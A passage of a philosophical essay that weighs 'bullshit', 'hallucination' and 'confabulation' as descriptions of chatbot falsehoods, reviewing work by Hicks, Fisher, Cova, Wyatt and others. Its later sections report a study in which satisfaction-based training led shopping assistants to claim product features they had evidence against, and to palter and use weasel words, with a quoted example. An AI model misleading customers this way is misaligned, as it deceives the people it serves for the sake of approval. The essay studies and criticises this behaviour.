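"ChatGPT is bullshit" suggests that models may produce hard bullshit as well as soft, if we can treat what a system is designed to do as its intention. ChatGPT is designed to seem like a writer who cares about the truth, and Frankfurt's bullshitter wants his audience to think much the same of him.

The paper reached far beyond philosophy, and Times Higher Education reported that people had read it more than 400,000 times. Its argument applies to everything a model writes. The same process produces "The capital of France is Paris" and the story about the pond, so on this view both are bullshit. This is consistent with Frankfurt, who never said bullshit had to be false. But if both are bullshit, the term can't explain why ChatGPT was right about Paris and wrong about John Major.

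### Can something that never cares be indifferent?

When we say a man doesn't care whether the bridge is open, we usually mean that he could have cared. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, therefore objects that only an agent capable of caring can be indifferent. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan raised a similar objection in 2025.

Hicks and colleagues can reply that indifference is just the absence of concern, so a machine without a mind would certainly be indifferent. But by that standard, the road sign that still reads "Bridge open" is also indifferent to the truth, and few people would say it is bullshitting. Fisher points out that we don't say this of the wind when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, because the wind isn't saying anything. If a model has no mind, it may not be saying anything either, and then it can't be indifferent to the truth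 of what it says.

The argument for hard bullshit has other problems. Pantsar and Fabry object that being able to describe ChatGPT *as if* it had intentions doesn't show that it has any. An interpretationist would disagree if the description explained ChatGPT's behaviour well enough. Pantsar and Fabry also object that appealing to ChatGPT's design changes the subject to its developers, and that there is no evidence that the developers meant to deceive users about what ChatGPT is for. The second objection seems right on any view of intentions. The developers could have wanted both a pleasant conversational style and accurate answers, and had more success with the style.

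### What models are built to do

Hicks and colleagues write that language models "are simply not designed to accurately represent the way the world is". That is roughly true of pre-training, but developers then post-train models partly for accuracy. Gunkel and Coghlan argue that post-trained models seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. In the conference talk *Output first*, Wyatt (2026) regards this objection as a strong reason to look for a different account of bullshit.

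Hicks and colleagues could reply that post-training rewards answers that *look* accurate to whoever scores them. This is sometimes true, but when scorers can check an answer, as with arithmetic or a program that has to run, training rewards correct answers. Whether a model's output depends on the truth may therefore vary with the subject and with how the developer scored the answers. Researchers can investigate this, but they can't settle it just by knowing that the model predicts words.

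Fisher also looks for something people can check, so she suggests asking whether the system has any procedure for verifying its answers, not whether it has the right attitude to truth. By her definition, a system is "mindlessly bullshitting" if it makes a claim in response to a factual question without first assessing whether the claim is true. The definition covers only factual questions, so a model that writes a short story is not bullshitting.

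A system can stop bullshitting in this sense, for example by comparing a draft answer with published sources before showing it to the user, retrieving a document and answering from that, or sending a calculation to a separate program. Fisher doesn't require the answer to be true or the sources to be good, since people who repeat a falsehood from a bad newspaper aren't bullshitting either. When she repeated her question about John Major in November 2023, ChatGPT replied that it knew of no such incident. At first she thought it had started checking its answers, but other users could still get false stories from similar questions. The change in its reply may have been due to randomness in how chatbots choose words.

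Her definition suits the systems that people now use better than the blanket charge does, because many of them search the web before they answer. But it isn't always clear what counts as an assessment. People say that Paris is the capital of France without looking it up, and nobody thinks they are bullshitting. Some of the research on probes suggests that a network can contain a marker of truth that affects what it writes. If so, it might also assess a claim without a separate, visible step. The lack of a visible check is a good reason for a user to be careful, but it doesn't prove that the truth played no part in the answer.

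### Bullshit without a bullshitter

Defining bullshit by what is wrong with the text also avoids questions about a model's mind. Cova argues for such an account in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*. Wyatt explains it with the example of a New Zealander in a pompous French restaurant who points at a dish on the menu. The waiter tells him it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and it turns out to be sardines in oil. An experienced diner could work out from the name what the dish contains, and whoever wrote the menu took care to match names to dishes, so indifference to the truth doesn't explain why the name is still bullshit.

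According to Florian Cova, an assertion is bullshit if it appears to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry but would turn out to contribute much less if a minimally competent person looked at it closely. Looking closely includes using easily available information to check whether the assertion is true, or at least based on reasonable evidence.

On Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. In one of his two examples, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Wyatt's version counts the list as bullshit but not the review, as most users would, whereas Hicks and colleagues would have to call both bullshit.

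But Wyatt's version also counts honest errors as bullshit. Suppose the woman at the filling station crossed the bridge an hour ago and sincerely tells the driver that it is open, not knowing that it has since closed. Her answer doesn't help him cross the river, so by Wyatt's definition it is bullshit. Wyatt can add that she isn't *bullshitting*, because he reserves that word for processes that produce bullshit more often than not. But her answer still counts as bullshit, so the word means little more than "useless". Cova's original version handles this case better, because she had reasonable evidence for what she said.

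Users can apply an output-based account to decide which answers to discard. The account is not meant to explain why the model produced those answers, which Wyatt treats as a separate question. It therefore avoids the objections to Hicks and colleagues by giving up the explanation that made "bullshit" an interesting alternative to "hallucination".

### Measuring the gap between belief and claim

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, kept the idea of indifference and tried to measure it. If a speaker doesn't care about the truth, what he claims should depend very little on what he believes. They estimate a model's belief $p$ by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gives to an answer. Then they record whether it claims the statement is true when it talks to a user. Their "Bullshit Index" is

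$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in those it claims are false, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation $r$ is 1 if the model always claims what it believes, which gives an index of 0. If its claims are unrelated to its beliefs, $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. If it always claims the opposite of what it believes, $r$ is −1 and the index is 0. Liang and colleagues interpret this case as systematic lying.

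Their main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. A customer can see the prices of three products and asks the assistant for one with a particular feature, such as a television with an OLED screen. The assistant has private information about the products, from which it can tell that the cheapest one has the feature, that it lacks the feature, or neither. Each of the 1,200 scenarios has three versions, and another language model classified the resulting 3,600 conversations.

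Liang and colleagues compared two small open models, Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of post-training, developers adjust a model so that it is more likely to give highly rated answers. Here the training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often each model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

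| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one conversation, the customer insisted on an OLED screen. Before the training, Llama-2-7b answered that its information didn't specify the screen type for two of the televisions and that the third was not OLED. After the training, it said that the two with unspecified screen types could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

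The training raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), and more than 80% of answers now got the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

The index doesn't cover paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out the risks. Liang and colleagues therefore counted it separately, along with empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. All four became more common in the shop after training. Paltering increased most (by 57.8%) and became nearly twice as harmful to customers' choices.

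These counts are less certain than the figures in the table. People agreed very little about which answers belonged in which category, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The language model that did the counting matched the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time. Some categories may also include honest caution. For example, "Studies suggest it may help in some cases" could be weasel wording in an advertisement or an accurate summary of weak evidence.

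### Does the gap show indifference?

These results seem to support the charge of bullshit. The models had the relevant information, but after training their claims depended on it much less. Frankfurt's bullshitter can also know the truth. He is a bullshitter because the truth doesn't guide what he says.

But the same results count against Hicks and colleagues' argument that language models are indifferent to truth by nature. Before the training on satisfaction, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 87.5% of the cases where it did and 11.8% of those where it didn't. It was already a language model that predicted words, yet its claims matched the facts fairly closely. So the indifference that Liang and colleagues found comes largely from a particular kind of training, and different training might reduce it.

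Even after the training, the models weren't completely indifferent to the truth. A speaker who ignored the truth would have claimed the feature equally often in all three rows of the table, but Llama-3-8b claimed it 30 percentage points less often when it had information that the product lacked the feature.

The index also has trouble distinguishing a bullshitter from an ordinary liar. A salesman might have 100 televisions, half of which have the feature. He is 90% confident that each of the good ones has it and 10% confident that each of the others does. He truthfully says that all 50 good ones have the feature, and he says the same of 49 of the 50 bad ones. His index is about 0.90, close to the maximum, so he looks like a bullshitter even though he has told 49 lies. To score as a liar, he would have to deny that the good televisions have the feature, but real liars mostly tell the truth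 when it suits them.

The rows of the table are therefore more informative than the index. "Bullshit" seems a reasonable description of the assistant's answer when it claimed the feature with no information about it. If it had information that the product lacked the feature, the false claim looks more like a knowing falsehood, and it would be a lie if the model also aimed to make the customer believe it. Training for satisfaction greatly increased both kinds of claim.

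Liang and colleagues also report index scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on another set of scenarios, in which the assistant promotes products with known faults. These scores are poor evidence of indifference because the assistant had negative information in every scenario. A perfectly honest model would have made much the same admission each time, leaving hardly any of the variation that a correlation needs. The printed correlations also don't fit the formula. One of them is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52 instead of the reported 0.952, so it is probably a misprint for −0.048.

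When prompts told the assistant to serve both the user and an institution with its own commercial interests, all four kinds of misleading language became more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a person's statements shifted like this when her employer had something to gain, "motivated distortion" would describe her behavior better than simple indifference to the truth. In the experiment, though, the interest belonged to the institution in the prompt.

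### What the choice of word changes

The three words imply different advice about when to trust a system. "Hallucination" suggests that the system is normally reliable but has occasional strange episodes, so a user might trust any answer that sounds sane. "Confabulation" suggests checking the details the system is least likely to have learned, such as references and the birthdays of obscure people. "Bullshit" suggests checking everything. For a general-purpose chatbot, "confabulation" is probably the most useful guide, because such systems get most common facts right. For a shopping assistant trained to please customers, "bullshit" is a better guide, because the assistant may mislead a customer about a feature even when it has the right information.

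The choice of word also affects whom people blame. Slater, Humphries and Michael Hicks warn in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that attributing agency to these programs may shift blame away from their programmers and users. The worry is sensible, but it applies to their own word, "bullshit", at least as much as to "hallucination". People don't usually blame someone for hallucinating, whereas bullshitting is something a person does and ought to stop doing. The distinction between soft and hard bullshit is meant to prevent this misunderstanding, but many people who hear that "ChatGPT is bullshit" will never learn of the distinction.

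Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like the word "hallucination" because it disguises a weakness in their products. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, and they cite researchers who used the word in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. But companies can benefit from the word even if they didn't choose it for that purpose, because "our product sometimes hallucinates" sounds more forgivable than "our product sometimes gives customers false information".

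A chatbot's apology can make it even less clear who is to blame for an error. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. They argue that chatbots produce apologies only because chatbots echo what people say, and doubt that chatbots are the kind of agents that can apologise. A user who accepts the apology anyway may trust the chatbot again even though nobody has taken responsibility for the error or fixed its cause.

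Pantsar and Fabry prefer to call a false answer "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or simply "wrong". These words don't require a theory of the model's mind and are enough for most purposes. If a chatbot tells a driver that a closed bridge is open, he only needs to know that the answer is wrong.

Somebody who wants to fix the system needs to know what kind of error it made. An invented article, a popular misconception, a change of answer to suit the user and a false claim about a television have different causes and remedies. A developer can distinguish them in plain language, reporting that the model "cited an article that doesn't exist" or "contradicted the product information it had", without deciding whether the model believes or cares about anything.

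"Error" isn't entirely neutral, because it suggests that something failed to work as it should. Pantsar and Fabry avoid the word because factual mistakes are an expected result of how chatbots work. It suits the shopping assistants even less, since they gave customers false assurances more often because training had rewarded answers that pleased them. If a company knew this and sold such an assistant anyway, calling its false claims "errors" would make the company's decision sound like an accident.
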